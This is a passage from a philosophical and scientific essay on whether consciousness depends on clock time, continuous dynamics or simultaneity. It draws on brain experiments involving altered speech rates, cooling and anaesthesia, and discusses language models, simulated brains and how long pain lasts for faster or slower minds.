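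Someone who finds that unacceptable might conclude that there was never any experience to interrupt. Buonomano leans this way. He thinks the theories of consciousness that fit the brain's continuous dynamics seem to rule out sentience in AI on conventional digital computers. He excepts integrated information theory, which he criticizes for being defined only for discrete systems. But the conclusion must then also hold for a simulation that nobody ever pauses, because the possibility of stopping a machine doesn't change what it did. If a surgeon could halt every molecule in a patient's brain for a year and then restart them all, few people would infer that the patient had never been conscious. The argument depends on the claim that consciousness requires continuous dynamics, and the pause mainly illustrates that claim.

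### Together in a window or together at an instant

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett has given the worry about scattered updates a precise form. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, treats time as a series of physical states and a moment of experience as a set of ingredients. Each ingredient is a property that holds in some states and not in others. Seeing a red ball, for instance, might have the ingredients "red" and "round". A window is a run of consecutive states. Write σ(i) for the i-th state in the window. There are two ways in which a window can contain the ingredients:

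- They *occur* in the window if for every ingredient there is some i such that the ingredient holds in σ(i).
- They are *co-instantiated* if there is some i such that every ingredient holds in σ(i).

The definitions differ only in the order of "every" and "some". For example, two colleagues who share a desk may each come to the office on some day of the week but never on the same day.

Bennett proves that co-instantiation implies occurrence but that occurrence does not imply co-instantiation. The first half is immediate, since a state in which all the ingredients hold is a state in which each of them holds. For the second half he needs only one counterexample, with three possible states:

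| State | Red | Round |
|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no |
| b | no | yes |
| c | yes | yes |

State c shows that the two properties can occur together. A system that passes through a and then b has been red and has been round, but never both at once. Bennett calls this mismatch the Temporal Gap. It can't arise if the window is a single state or if there is only one ingredient.

The gap also closes if each ingredient, once true, stays true until the window ends. For example, if red appears in the second state of a window and round appears in the fifth, both hold in the fifth.

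To apply the theorem to computers, Bennett defines an architecture's concurrency capacity as the largest number of contributors that can be active at one time. The serial processor above has a capacity of one. It updates neurons 1, 500 and 1,000 within a millisecond but never two at once, and a longer window wouldn't change that. Four processors could co-instantiate up to four contributors, which is too few for a moment that requires five.

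This argument is sound and, as Bennett says, elementary, but he needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about consciousness. That premise, called StrongSync in the first version of the paper and Chord in the published one, is that a moment is experienced only if all its ingredients are true together at some instant within its window. The rival premise, WeakSync or Arpeggio, allows the ingredients to occur one after another, like the notes of a broken chord. Under StrongSync, no program on a strictly sequential machine could have an experience that required two or more contributors at once, but under WeakSync it might.

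Bennett acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show which of these premises is true. He treats the stronger one as a working hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and offers some evidence for it. When people consciously see a briefly shown stimulus, distant areas of the cortex synchronize at fast rhythms, though local activity is much the same when they miss it. During dreamless sleep, a magnetic pulse to the cortex can produce a strong response, but the response stays local.

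These findings support the idea that consciousness requires parts of the brain to coordinate. They are weaker evidence that the parts must all be in some state at one instant. In the magnetic pulse experiments, the response spreads from one area to another, so it reaches them at different times. Sleep removes this spread of influence, but a system could pass influence around without all the ingredients ever being present at once.

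### Delays in a living brain

The living brain is a harder test of the premise, because signals between regions take time. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, uses published estimates of how long a signal takes to cross between hemispheres in 15 individual primates. The one-way time was over 25 ms in four animals for fibres of median thickness, and over 5 ms in ten animals for the fastest fibres.

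A human brain is about 0.15 m across, and Bennett takes 10 m/s as a rough speed for signals between the hemispheres. A signal from one side to the other would then need 15 ms. A single spike lasts about 1 ms, so by the time its effect arrives on the far side the spike has been over for 14 ms. If the ingredients of experience were individual spikes, a spike on the left and the spike it triggered on the right could never be co-instantiated. (Spikes in the two hemispheres can still coincide, for example when a third region drives both.)

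The brain passes Bennett's test because he chooses ingredients that last long enough to overlap. He estimates that a pattern of cortical activity typically persists for 10 to 100 ms. If two patterns each last 50 ms and one starts 15 ms after the other, they overlap for 35 ms.

But in the serial example, the record that neuron 1 fired stays in memory until the processor has delivered all the spikes, so the records for neurons 1, 500 and 1,000 are all present from 1,000 to 2,000 µs. Even a machine that works one neuron at a time therefore co-instantiates the ingredients for half of every step if stored records count as ingredients, but never does if only active updates count. The theorem doesn't settle which of these counts. Bennett acknowledges that real machines aren't perfectly sequential and that the practical question is which physical scale of concurrency matters.

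Bennett could reply that a stored record does nothing until the processor fetches it, while patterns in a brain act on one another as long as they last. His later paper moves in this direction by adding that the sites of the ingredients must exchange signals both ways within the window. The addition is sensible, since a paused computer with all three records in its memory would satisfy co-instantiation for the whole of Shiller's thousand years. But the case against the computer then depends less on simultaneity and more on how its parts influence one another, which is close to the objection that integrated information theory makes.

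Bennett's title and his emphasis on *when* a machine computes might suggest that he supports the clock reading. He doesn't. Two patterns that overlap in a brain still overlap when the whole brain speeds up. His bound on size shows what would fail. When persistence is what closes the gap, a single conscious moment can extend over a distance of at most

D = κvτ,

where v is the signal speed, τ is how long the ingredients persist and κ depends on the pattern of connections. For regions that communicate through a central hub, κ is 1. With v = 10 m/s and τ = 50 ms, D is 0.5 m, which leaves plenty of room for a human brain. Suppose an engineer sped up the neurons tenfold and left the long fibres alone. The patterns would last 5 ms and D would fall to 5 cm, a third of the brain's width. The brain would stop fitting at a k of about 3.3. Since only some of its parts sped up, it fails on the internal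 reading too.

Bennett also proposes an experiment in which researchers build two systems with the same behaviour, one that updates its parts together and one that updates them in turn, and measure how long a window each needs for its ingredients to occur and to be co-instantiated. Researchers could take these measurements, but the results wouldn't show which system, if either, had experience, because both would give identical reports about it.

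### Time in language models

Unlike a simulated brain, a language model has no counter marked in milliseconds. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each in a separate computation whose duration depends on the hardware and on demand from other users. The same 200-token reply might take 4 s on an idle server and 20 s on a busy one.

Since there are no simulated seconds, k is undefined and the readings are hard to apply. On the clock reading, a requirement of 100 to 300 ms would cover 5 to 15 tokens on the idle server and 1 to 3 on the busy one, so whether the model meets the criterion might depend on server load. The internal reading needs a reference, such as a neuron's membrane time constant, and the model has no obvious equivalent. On the coupling reading, the model should keep pace with its user, but it receives each message whole, however long the user took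 to type it. Unless the text includes the time, the model's input is the same whether the user replies after two seconds or two weeks.

In Middlebrooks's interview *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (2025), Buonomano says that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, track order but not time. They distinguish "I am" from "Am I" by attaching a position to each word and processing the words in parallel. He says that if someone asks ChatGPT to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of France, it either answers at once or runs a separate program to wait.

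Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) explores what it would mean to talk about the experience of a chatbot, limiting the discussion to chatbots of early 2024, without tools or memory across conversations. Shanahan points out that an operator can pause the computation between two turns of a conversation, between two tokens, or partway through a token, for any length of time, without changing the output. Brains, however, have to keep up with the physical world. If a mouse's brain paused while a cat was chasing the mouse, the cat would catch it.

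Shanahan argues that a language model's stop-start computation doesn't imply that its experience, if it had any, would be a string of isolated instants. The psychologist William James compared that kind of consciousness to a glow-worm's spark, which lights up only the point it covers. He thought human experience was more like a saddle, with some breadth, from which we look both backwards and forwards in time. Shanahan's reasons are that the whole conversation so far affects how a model computes its next token, and that the purpose of the computation is to predict what comes next. So nothing in the design rules out an awareness of the recent past and the near future.

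Shanahan does see a difference in how the moments would relate to one another. An animal sees much the same thing from one moment to the next, so its experience might be like a string of pearls. Successive tokens don't resemble each other, so he suggests a necklace of randomly coloured beads. This assumes that the content of each moment is only the latest token. If it were everything the model takes into account, neighbouring beads would be nearly identical, since a 1,000-token conversation shares 999 tokens with the conversation one token earlier. Shanahan wouldn't expect an experiment to settle this. He offers his images as ways of speaking that might seem right, and he suspects that for some artefacts there is no further fact about how they experience time.

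The Temporal Gap has a counterpart in agents, which are language models that a surrounding program keeps working on a task over many turns. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies Bennett's theorem to them. An agent may bring up its name, role, constraints and goals at different points in a task, and pass a check on each, without all four ever being active at the same step. This matters in practice because a constraint that is missing when the agent makes a decision can't restrain it. The remedy is again persistence, which a developer can supply by including all four in the text the model receives at every step.

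Some people think that consciousness requires a continuous stream of computation, which a language model lacks between one reply and the next. Buonomano believes that most theories of consciousness implicitly assume something like this. His examples are global workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and higher-order theories, on which the brain must represent its own states. On such theories, he says, consciousness is like music and exists only as it flows through time.

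If a stream only requires each state to grow out of the one before, a simulated brain has one even when it is paused. A transformer is a less clear case because it carries its past forward as text, along with stored intermediate results that a server can delete and recompute without changing the reply. If a stream must instead never stop, an operator could provide one by having the model generate text that nobody reads whenever it would otherwise be idle. Two servers could then give the same user the same replies, but only the one that filled its idle time would have a stream. A theorist could avoid that result by allowing short gaps, like the 10 ms in which the serial processor turned to another job, and ruling out long ones. The limit would be a length of clock time, and the theorist would need a physical reason for choosing it.

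## What experiments show when stimuli or brains change speed

Nobody has run a whole human brain at a different speed, so experiments test the clock, internal and coupling readings only indirectly. Researchers have changed the speed of what people hear, warmed and cooled living brains, and measured the timescales of brain activity in people who have lost consciousness.

### Windows that ignore the speed of speech

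Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024) estimate in a preprint, *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*, that the duration of a typical phoneme (a single speech sound) varies about sixfold across speakers and utterances. When a speaker slows down, a region of auditory cortex that combines sound over one word must stretch its integration window, whereas a region that combines sound over a fixed 100 ms takes in less of the word.

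To see which happens, Norman-Haignere and colleagues recorded from electrodes implanted in 15 people with epilepsy. The patients heard a spoken story in two versions, one stretched and one compressed by a factor of √3 (about 1.73), with the pitch unchanged. Every syllable so lasted three times as long in the slow version as in the fast one.

The researchers cut the story into segments of 37 ms to 3 s and played each segment in two contexts, for example with its natural neighbours and with random ones. If a region's window is shorter than the segment, at some moment the window lies wholly inside the segment, and the neighbours don't affect the response at that moment. The shortest segment that produces such a moment gives an estimate of the window's length.

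The median window was 80 ms near primary auditory cortex, 130 ms farther out and 272 ms farthest away. It hardly depended on the speed of the speech at any of the three distances, and across 110 electrodes the median was only about 4% longer for the slow version. If windows had lengthened in proportion to the words, a 130 ms window for fast speech would have grown to 390 ms for slow speech. A 4% increase brings it to about 135 ms.

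This null result would mean little if the method couldn't detect windows that do follow speech, so the researchers tested it on DeepSpeech2, an artificial network that transcribes speech. The network's early layers had windows fixed in time, and its later layers had windows that stretched with the words, although it had been trained only on natural speech. An untrained copy showed no such change between layers. The method can therefore detect flexible windows, and it found almost none in auditory cortex.

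*Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window* reports the same result in ferrets, whose integration windows did not change when researchers stretched and compressed speech and ferret calls by a factor of two.

Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal scaling of neural responses to compressed and dilated natural speech*, seem to have found the opposite. They used functional MRI to record brain activity while people listened to a seven-minute story played at 50%, 75%, 100%, 150% or 200% of its original length, with 15 people in each condition. They rescaled each brain recording to the story's original length and compared it with the responses of 11 other people who had heard the story at normal speed.

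When the story was played at 75% to 200% of its original length, the rescaled responses matched about as well as the responses to the unaltered story did, even where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, a region that responds reliably only when whole paragraphs are intact. At 50%, the match weakened and listeners understood less. Lerner and colleagues concluded that the brain accumulates information on a relative timescale.

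Norman-Haignere and colleagues think that rescaled responses are poor evidence of rescaled windows. Suppose a region only averages the loudness of the last 100 ms. If the story plays at half speed, the loudness rises and falls half as fast, and so does the average. Compressing this slower response to the original length would give a good match to the normal-speed response, although the window is still 100 ms. In their own patients, responses stretched with the speech while the windows stayed the same length. Responses stretched even in the untrained network.

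The objection is weaker for the region that depends on paragraphs. A window fixed at 30 s would cover 30 s of the original story at normal speed but only 15 s of it at half speed, so the responses ought to differ. Lerner and colleagues found a match, which is some evidence that long windows are flexible. The evidence isn't strong, because the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.32 and the region might respond mostly to the last few seconds. Norman-Haignere and colleagues had too few long segments to measure windows of several seconds, and they accept that regions beyond auditory cortex may follow the structure of speech.

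The same doubt applies to Kumar and colleagues' study of film viewers, in which the brain's autocorrelation windows followed those of the dialogue. A region's activity will stay correlated with itself for longer when its input changes slowly, whether or not the region's own processing has slowed.

### Milliseconds or membrane time constants?

Norman-Haignere and colleagues changed the sound but not the brain, so their data fit two descriptions of auditory cortex. They say that it integrates over "absolute time", which seems to support the clock reading. Nima Mesgarani, a senior author of the study, says in the University of Rochester article *Millisecond Windows of Time May Be Key to How We Hear* that it works on a "fixed, internal timescale".

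In the notation of the rescaling result, a listener's brain follows dx/dt = F(x, u(t)). Stretching the speech slows the input u(t) but doesn't change F. The neurons' membrane time constants and the time signals take to travel between neurons stay the same. With a membrane time constant of 20 ms, a window that stays at 130 ms therefore also stays at 6.5 time constants.

Changing the brain's speed would replace F with kF, which rescales both durations and keeps their ratio.

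| | Window | Membrane time constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain, fast speech | 130 ms | 20 ms | 6.5 |
| Living brain, slow speech | about 135 ms | 20 ms | about 6.8 |
| Brain at k = 10 | 13 ms | 2 ms | 6.5 |

Norman-Haignere and colleagues' result is evidence that the brain doesn't continually adjust its short auditory windows to fit the units it hears, which weakens one reason for the coupling reading. It doesn't settle whether windows matter because of their length in milliseconds or because of their ratio to other brain processes, since both views predict it.

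### How mismatched listeners fare

Retimed speech is more informative about the coupling reading because it reproduces cases B and C on a small scale. By the rescaling result, a brain at k = 2 hearing live speech goes through the same states, twice as fast, as an ordinary brain hearing speech at half speed. Similarly, an ordinary brain hearing compressed speech goes through the same states as a slow brain hearing live speech, but faster.

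Lerner and colleagues tested how well 20 other people understood their story in a mock scanner with scanner noise. *A Temporal Bottleneck in the Language Comprehension Network* describes a functional MRI study of spoken and written sentences at five rates. People found the sentences challenging at 40% of natural duration and unintelligible at 20%. Together, the two studies give a rough picture of how brains running at different speeds would follow a live speaker.

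| Duration of the speech | Equivalent speed of a brain hearing live speech | How well people understood |
|---|---|---|
| 200% | k = 2 | 91% of sentence meaning |
| 150% | k = 1.5 | 92% |
| 100% | k = 1 | 94% |
| 75% | k = 0.75 | 87% |
| 50% | k = 0.5 | 65% |
| 40% | k = 0.4 | challenging |
| 20% | k = 0.2 | unintelligible |

Slowing speech impairs comprehension much less than speeding it up. *Phase Alignment of Low-Frequency Neural Activity to the Amplitude Envelope of Speech* reports that listeners adapted immediately to speech slowed by a factor of three, which corresponds to k = 3. So a moderately fast brain would probably follow live conversation well, while a brain at half speed would already struggle. According to *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations*, earlier studies found flawless performance when speech was moderately compressed and a sharp drop beyond that.

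Listeners who understand nothing are still awake and hear a stream of sound. This supports the weaker version of the coupling reading, on which coupling affects what someone experiences but not whether they experience anything. The experiments can't rule out the stronger version, because they change the timing of only one sense for a few minutes while the listener's body and surroundings keep their usual pace.

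Oded Ghitza and Steven Greenberg showed in 2009 that fast speech is hard to understand partly because of how often new material arrives. When they compressed synthetic sentences to a third of their length, listeners got fewer than half the words right. They then cut the compressed speech into 40 ms fragments and put silence between them. Listeners made the fewest errors when each silence lasted 80 ms. They made more errors when the silences were longer, or when the silences averaged 80 ms but varied in length.

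Each 40 ms fragment held 120 ms of the original speech. With 80 ms of silence after each one, a new fragment began every 120 ms, so the sentence kept its original average pace. The sounds inside each fragment still played at three times their original speed, but listeners could decode them if they had time to recover before the next fragment.

Ghitza and Greenberg explained this by a brain rhythm that groups speech into packets. The best spacing gave about eight packets per second, close to the rate of syllables in rapid speech. The locking model described earlier works similarly. *Phase Alignment* instead proposes that groups of neurons respond to each sudden rise in loudness and then need a short rest before they can respond again, so silence would help by giving them that rest.

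Under either explanation, the limit depends on how long some brain process takes, whether a cycle or a rest period. If that process takes 120 ms in a living brain, it would take 12 ms at k = 10, raising the limit to about 80 packets per second. Adding silence would not help a slow brain in live conversation, because it would still fall behind, as it does with slowed recordings.

### Warming and cooling the brain

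Changing body temperature is the simplest way to change the speed of a living brain, because chemical reactions run faster when they are warmer. Q₁₀ is the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C. It is typically about 3 for the opening and closing of ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, but only about 1.3 for the flow of ions through an open channel.

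A rise of ΔT degrees multiplies a process's speed by Q₁₀^(ΔT/10). A fever of 2 °C therefore speeds up the first process by a factor of 3^0.2, or about 25%, and the second by a factor of 1.3^0.2, or about 5%. The ratio of their speeds changes by about 18%, so a fever doesn't speed up the whole brain by a single factor k.

In 1933 the physiologist Hudson Hoagland reported asking his wife, who had influenza, to count to sixty at what she judged to be one number per second. The higher her temperature, the faster she counted. In 1966 Alan Baddeley found that divers counted more slowly after getting cold in the sea. John Wearden and Ian Penton-Voak reviewed such studies in 1995 and concluded that people's sense of time generally speeds up when their bodies are warm and slows down when they are cold.

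These experiments test judgements of duration, and all the participants were conscious. The changes of speed were also too small to count against any of the readings. A brain process with a Q₁₀ of 3 that takes 200 ms at 37 °C would take about 250 ms at 35 °C and 144 ms at 40 °C. Both durations are within the 100 to 300 ms range that Northoff and Zilio give for forming a single content.

Deeper cooling does end consciousness, usually at a core temperature around 30 °C. The same process would take about 430 ms at that temperature, well outside the band, and a defender of the clock reading could cite this as evidence. But a process with a Q₁₀ of 3 has then slowed to 46% of its usual speed and one with a Q₁₀ of 1.3 to only 83%, so the brain's internal ratios have changed too. Low temperature also reduces blood flow and breathing, so we can't tell from hypothermic patients which of these changes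 matters.

Cooling one small part of the brain gives a cleaner result. In 2008 Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled HVC, a cluster of neurons that zebra finches need for singing, while the birds sang. The song slowed by up to 45% at every scale, from the shortest sounds to the whole song, and the sounds changed only slightly. Cooling RA, the next cluster on the pathway to the vocal muscles, had no observable effect on the timing. Long and Fee inferred that circuits in HVC control the tempo, perhaps through groups of neurons that trigger one another in a chain.

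This is good evidence that a sequence of brain activity can keep its internal proportions when it slows down. But the bird as a whole did not slow uniformly. If every process in its brain and body had slowed by 45%, the pitch would have fallen by about half an octave, as it does when a tape plays slowly. The pitch stayed close to normal because the rest of the song system ran at its usual speed.

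### Awake brains that change their own tempo

Parts of the cortex can also speed up or slow down without a change in temperature. In 2018, Jing Wang, Mehrdad Jazayeri and colleagues reported recordings from monkeys that had learned to wait either 800 ms or 1,500 ms before moving. Neurons in the medial frontal cortex fired in much the same patterns for both intervals, but stretched or compressed in time. Neurons in the thalamus that send signals to this area didn't show the same scaling, so the researchers concluded that it arises in the cortex. In artificial networks they trained on the task, the strength of a steady external input set the speed of the activity.

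The longer pattern lasted almost twice as long as the shorter one, and there is no reason to think that the monkeys' membrane time constants doubled with it. The ratio of pattern duration to membrane time constant must have changed by a similar factor from one trial to the next, while the animals were awake. If the internal reading required every ratio in the brain to stay constant, ordinary waking brains would not satisfy it. Its supporters need to specify which ratios matter and how much they can vary.

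People's intrinsic timescales also vary. Raposo, Fiebelkorn and colleagues (2025, *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales*) asked 14 people to watch either two or four places on a screen for a target. They estimated a timescale from how each person's reaction times rose and fell with the length of the wait for the target. It averaged 0.09 s for two places and 0.16 s for four. In a separate group of 23 people, timescales in EEG recordings became shorter once the target appeared.

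The reaction-time figures come from behaviour, so they aren't directly comparable with autocorrelation windows in brain signals. The EEG result is another reason to state a clock-time requirement as a range.

### Rhythms and windows across species

Comparisons between species seem at first to favour clock time. György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer (2013) pointed out that mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume during evolution, while their main rhythms have kept roughly the same frequencies. For example, a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second occurs in both mice and people.

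Signals take longer to cross a bigger brain. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, which makes it about 14 times as wide. If signals travelled at the same speed in both, a crossing that took 5 ms in the mouse would take about 70 ms in a person, almost three cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer propose that larger brains compensate with some very thick long-distance fibres. Signal speed in an insulated fibre is roughly proportional to the fibre's thickness, so a fibre 14 times as thick would make up for the extra distance. Its cross-section would also be about 200 times as large, which is presumably why only a minority of fibres are this thick.

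Mammalian brains have thus evolved to use a good deal of space to keep these rhythms at the same speed. This doesn't show that consciousness depends on clock time rather than relative timing. Mammals share the same kinds of ion channels and receptors, so the ratio of a rhythm to a membrane time constant has stayed roughly the same too. The rhythms may also have kept their speed because mammals of all sizes live among events whose timing doesn't depend on their brains, such as falling objects and approaching predators. The evidence would separate the two readings only if small mammals ran all their brain processes faster by the same factor, and they don't.

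Integration windows have differed more between species than rhythms have. *The representation of time windows in primate auditory cortex* reviews studies which mostly suggest that human auditory cortex integrates sound over windows longer than 100 ms, while monkey auditory cortex uses shorter ones. *Evolutionary Elongation of the Time Window of Integration in Auditory Cortex*, which compares macaques and humans, also supports a longer human window. The difference probably reflects the sounds each species listens to. Changes in loudness 3 to 10 times per second, corresponding to windows of 100 to 333 ms, seem critical for understanding syllables, whereas the changes that distinguish macaque calls are faster, at 5 to 20 per second.

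If monkeys are conscious, requiring at least 100 ms for auditory integration, a figure taken from human data, would wrongly exclude much of their hearing. Requiring the exact human ratio of integration windows to the rhythms that both species share would do no better, because the windows differ. The pattern fits a kind of coupling, but one that evolution built in over millions of years, so it would persist in a silent room or a simulated copy.

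### Do unconscious brains just run slow?

Loss of consciousness provides a more direct test. On the internal reading, a brain whose processes all slowed by the same factor would stay conscious, so losing consciousness should involve a change in the brain's timescales relative to one another. On the clock reading, longer timescales alone could cause the loss, if the theory sets an upper limit on them.

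Buccellato, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Disrupted relationship between intrinsic neural timescales and alpha peak frequency*, recorded five minutes of resting EEG from 81 patients with brain injuries and 20 healthy people. Of the patients, 39 were in unresponsive wakefulness, in which people open their eyes but show no behavioural signs of awareness. The other 42 were minimally conscious and showed some signs of awareness. The researchers also studied 20 surgical patients before and during anaesthesia, ten with sevoflurane and ten with ketamine.

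The autocorrelation window, measured as ACW-0, averaged 0.184 s in the healthy group, 0.320 s in unresponsive patients and 0.305 s in minimally conscious patients. It also lengthened under both anaesthetics.

Because the windows lengthened, a minimum duration can't explain the loss of consciousness. An upper limit doesn't fit these figures either, because the surgical patients about to receive ketamine had a longer average window while awake (0.211 s) than those under sevoflurane had while unconscious (0.207 s). The groups were small, and a defender of the clock reading could reply that the relevant process isn't the autocorrelation window.

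The same recordings can be used to check whether the slowing was uniform. Buccellato and colleagues also measured the alpha rhythm, which runs at about 10 cycles per second in a resting person. If everything in a brain had slowed by the same factor, the lengthening of its window would give its k, and its alpha rhythm should have slowed by that factor too. For example, a window that grows from 0.184 s to 0.320 s implies a k of 0.184/0.320, or about 0.57. The alpha rhythm should then have fallen from the healthy group's 9.86 Hz to about 5.7 Hz.

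| Group | Window, conscious to altered state | Implied k | Alpha expected at that k | Alpha measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevoflurane | 0.148 s to 0.207 s | 0.71 | 7.1 Hz | 8.7 Hz |
| Ketamine | 0.211 s to 0.280 s | 0.75 | 7.2 Hz | 8.3 Hz |
| Unresponsive wakefulness | 0.184 s to 0.320 s | 0.57 | 5.7 Hz | 8.9 Hz |
| Minimally conscious | 0.184 s to 0.305 s | 0.60 | 5.9 Hz | 8.9 Hz |

In every group the alpha rhythm slowed much less than the window lengthened, which suggests that the slowing wasn't uniform. But the method covered only 7 to 13 Hz, so it would have missed a rhythm that had fallen to 5.7 Hz and returned a higher figure from whatever activity remained in that range. The anaesthesia data are slightly better evidence, because the values expected from uniform slowing are just inside the range. For ketamine, though, Buccellato and colleagues also give a second average of 0.247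 s, calculated electrode by electrode. With that figure the expected alpha rhythm is 8.2 Hz, almost exactly what they measured.

The relation between the two measures across the scalp is stronger evidence against uniform slowing. In healthy people, electrodes with longer windows tended to have slower alpha rhythms. The rank correlation was −0.42, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly opposite. Uniform slowing multiplies every window by one number and every frequency by another, which changes neither order, so the correlation should stay at −0.42. But it was 0.11 in the unresponsive patients and 0.40 in the minimally conscious ones. Under sevoflurane it went from −0.44 to 0.26.

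So the pattern had changed as well as the length, as the internal reading predicts. But the results across patients are awkward for that reading. The minimally conscious patients, who showed more signs of awareness, were further from the healthy pattern than the unresponsive ones, although the difference between the two patient groups wasn't statistically significant. The two groups also didn't differ reliably in the length of their windows or the speed of their alpha rhythms. Ketamine is another difficulty, since people often report dreamlike experiences after it, and Buccellato and colleagues acknowledge that its subjective effects are poorly understood.

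In a second study, *Dynamic topographies of intrinsic neural timescales*, Buccellato, Zang and colleagues (2025) mapped how autocorrelation windows varied across the scalp from moment to moment. They rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1 before sorting the maps into four recurring types, so lengthening every window by the same factor would not have affected the sorting.

Healthy people spent more of their time than patients did in two maps with the usual gradient between regions with short windows and regions with long ones. Patients spent more of their time in a flatter map, where the windows were more alike. This map partly resembled the distribution of alpha power across the scalp, so it may not reflect timescales alone. But the maps stayed largely the same when the researchers filtered out the alpha rhythm and repeated the analysis.

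The order of the maps also differed. On a scale where shuffled sequences scored 0.89, healthy people averaged 0.67 and unresponsive patients 0.83, so the patients' sequences were closer to random. Earlier maps also lost their influence on later ones faster in the unresponsive patients, at a rate of 0.39 per step compared with 0.30 in healthy people.

That last result is the opposite of what we would expect from a brain that has merely slowed down. At k = 0.57, each map should last longer by the clock, and the influence of past maps should fade more slowly, at about 0.17 per step, although the real figure would be somewhat different because neighbouring measurements overlap in time. The minimally conscious patients fell in between on both measures but didn't differ reliably from either of the other groups. Neither measure of randomness tested was related to the patients' scores on a clinical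 scale of responsiveness.

The evidence therefore favours a disrupted pattern over a uniform slowing, but it doesn't show that consciousness depends on the pattern. The patients had both longer windows and a disturbed pattern, and injuries that disturb both will also disturb much else. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would need a person whose brain processes had all slowed by the same large factor. No drug or injury is known to do this, and cooling changes some processes far more than others.

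Researchers could still look for smaller uniform changes in existing recordings. They could search for the alpha rhythm over a wider range, perhaps 3 to 13 Hz, and calculate the implied k separately for each rhythm and each region's window. If the values agreed in an unconscious patient, that would count against the internal reading, unless something other than timing had also failed. If they agreed in someone awake and alert, and k was low enough to take the relevant process outside the stated band, that would count against the clock reading.

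## How long an experience lasts for a faster or slower mind

Nobody can report what a minute is like for a brain running at another speed. Suppose a simulated woman stays conscious when k rises to 10. Her brain then goes through ten minutes' worth of states in one minute of clock time. She might have ten minutes of experience in that minute, one minute, or some other amount.

### Six minutes of pain at different speeds

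The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky favour the first answer. They imagine an upload, a digital copy of a human brain, that runs 1,000 times faster and watches through a camera as someone drops a coffee mug. One second outside is about 17 minutes for the upload, which can finish the newspaper before the mug lands. They propose, but don't argue for, a principle of subjective rate of time, which holds that where the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts."

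For an accurate simulation, subjective duration in their sense is simulated time, which is not the same as how long the experience seems to have lasted. They point out that a stimulant can make thoughts race and more time seem to have passed, while the brain's basic computations probably run at much the same speed.

Suppose the simulated woman has a headache that lasts six simulated minutes.

| | k = 10 | k = 1 | k = 1/10 |
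|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time the headache takes | 36 s | 6 min | 1 h |
| Simulated time it takes | 6 min | 6 min | 6 min |
| Simulated time in one hour of clock time | 10 h | 1 h | 6 min |

If the headache ends on its own, it is equally bad at every speed under the principle. If it lasts until someone treats it, an hour's delay means ten hours of experienced pain at k = 10 and six minutes at k = 1/10, so a nurse with one dose should treat the fast woman first.

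Measuring by the clock reverses both results. An hour's delay is equally bad at every speed, but the same headache lasts 100 times as long at k = 1/10 as at k = 10. An operator could then spare the woman most of her pain by moving her to a faster machine, even though she would go through the same states and make the same complaints.

The choice also affects how much weight people give to animals. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments as humans in the same clock time. It infers that a minute of their pain probably involves more suffering than a minute of pain in comparable animals with slower experience.

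### What could make time feel longer?

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen argues against the principle. He starts by separating felt duration from beliefs about elapsed time. Someone in pain for six minutes who always believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. (The feverish and chilled people who miscounted seconds were also only judging duration.) So if subjective duration matters, it must be something in the experience itself.

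We can't use a feeling that time is dragging to measure how long an experience lasts for someone, because a woman whose whole world runs at k = 10 would feel nothing unusual. Mogensen asks which psychological quantity changes when time seems to slow down for a person, and whether its normal value might differ between minds. He considers two candidates for this quantity.

The philosopher Ian Phillips (2013) argues in *Perceiving the Passing of Time* that we perceive durations only relative to one another, and that our own thoughts, memories and mental images provide a constant standard of comparison. He cites interviews with people who had believed they were about to die, in which 78% reported that time had passed abnormally, almost always more slowly, and 68% reported that their thoughts had speeded up. A climber who falls for one second may have far more thoughts than she normally has in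 a second. She can describe this as the world slowing down or as her mind speeding up, but her experience of the fall still lasts one second.

Mogensen finds this plausible as an account of why time feels slow, but he sees no reason why it should make a pain worse. Faster thoughts might bring more dread or draw attention to the pain, but that would make the pain more intense, not longer. He also doubts that there is a common unit for comparing the amount of thinking in very different minds.

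This objection is persuasive about the climber, whose thoughts speed up relative to everything else. It is less clearly relevant to a simulated brain, where the processes that produce pain speed up along with the thoughts. Phillips discusses an Earth on which everything happens twice as fast, and concludes that its inhabitants would be aware of duration exactly as we are. By the same reasoning, the woman's headache would feel as long to her at k = 10 as at k = 1.

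He adds that gradual speeding-up needs more careful treatment. He also holds that an experience lasts as long as the event it presents seems to last. If the woman heard a one-second tone at k = 1 and the same simulated tone at k = 10, the tones would presumably seem equally long, but the second experience would last a tenth of a second by the clock. It is hard to see how each experience could last as long as its tone seemed to.

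The other candidate is the number of separate frames in an experience. In another experiment with offset lines, the offsets came at 0, 330 and 490 ms. The first two cancelled out, but the third didn't cancel the second, although those two were closer together. This suggests that vision updates in separate windows of about 450 ms. If each window is one frame, six simulated minutes contain about 800 frames at any speed, and at k = 10 they take 36 s of clock time. If each frame counted equally towards the badness of a pain, the principle would follow.

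Mogensen replies that a mind could also be continuous, with no frames. If we treated each unbroken spell of consciousness in such a mind as one experience, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. He concludes that frames can't be the basic unit of pain, so if their number matters, it must be for some other reason, and he can think of two.

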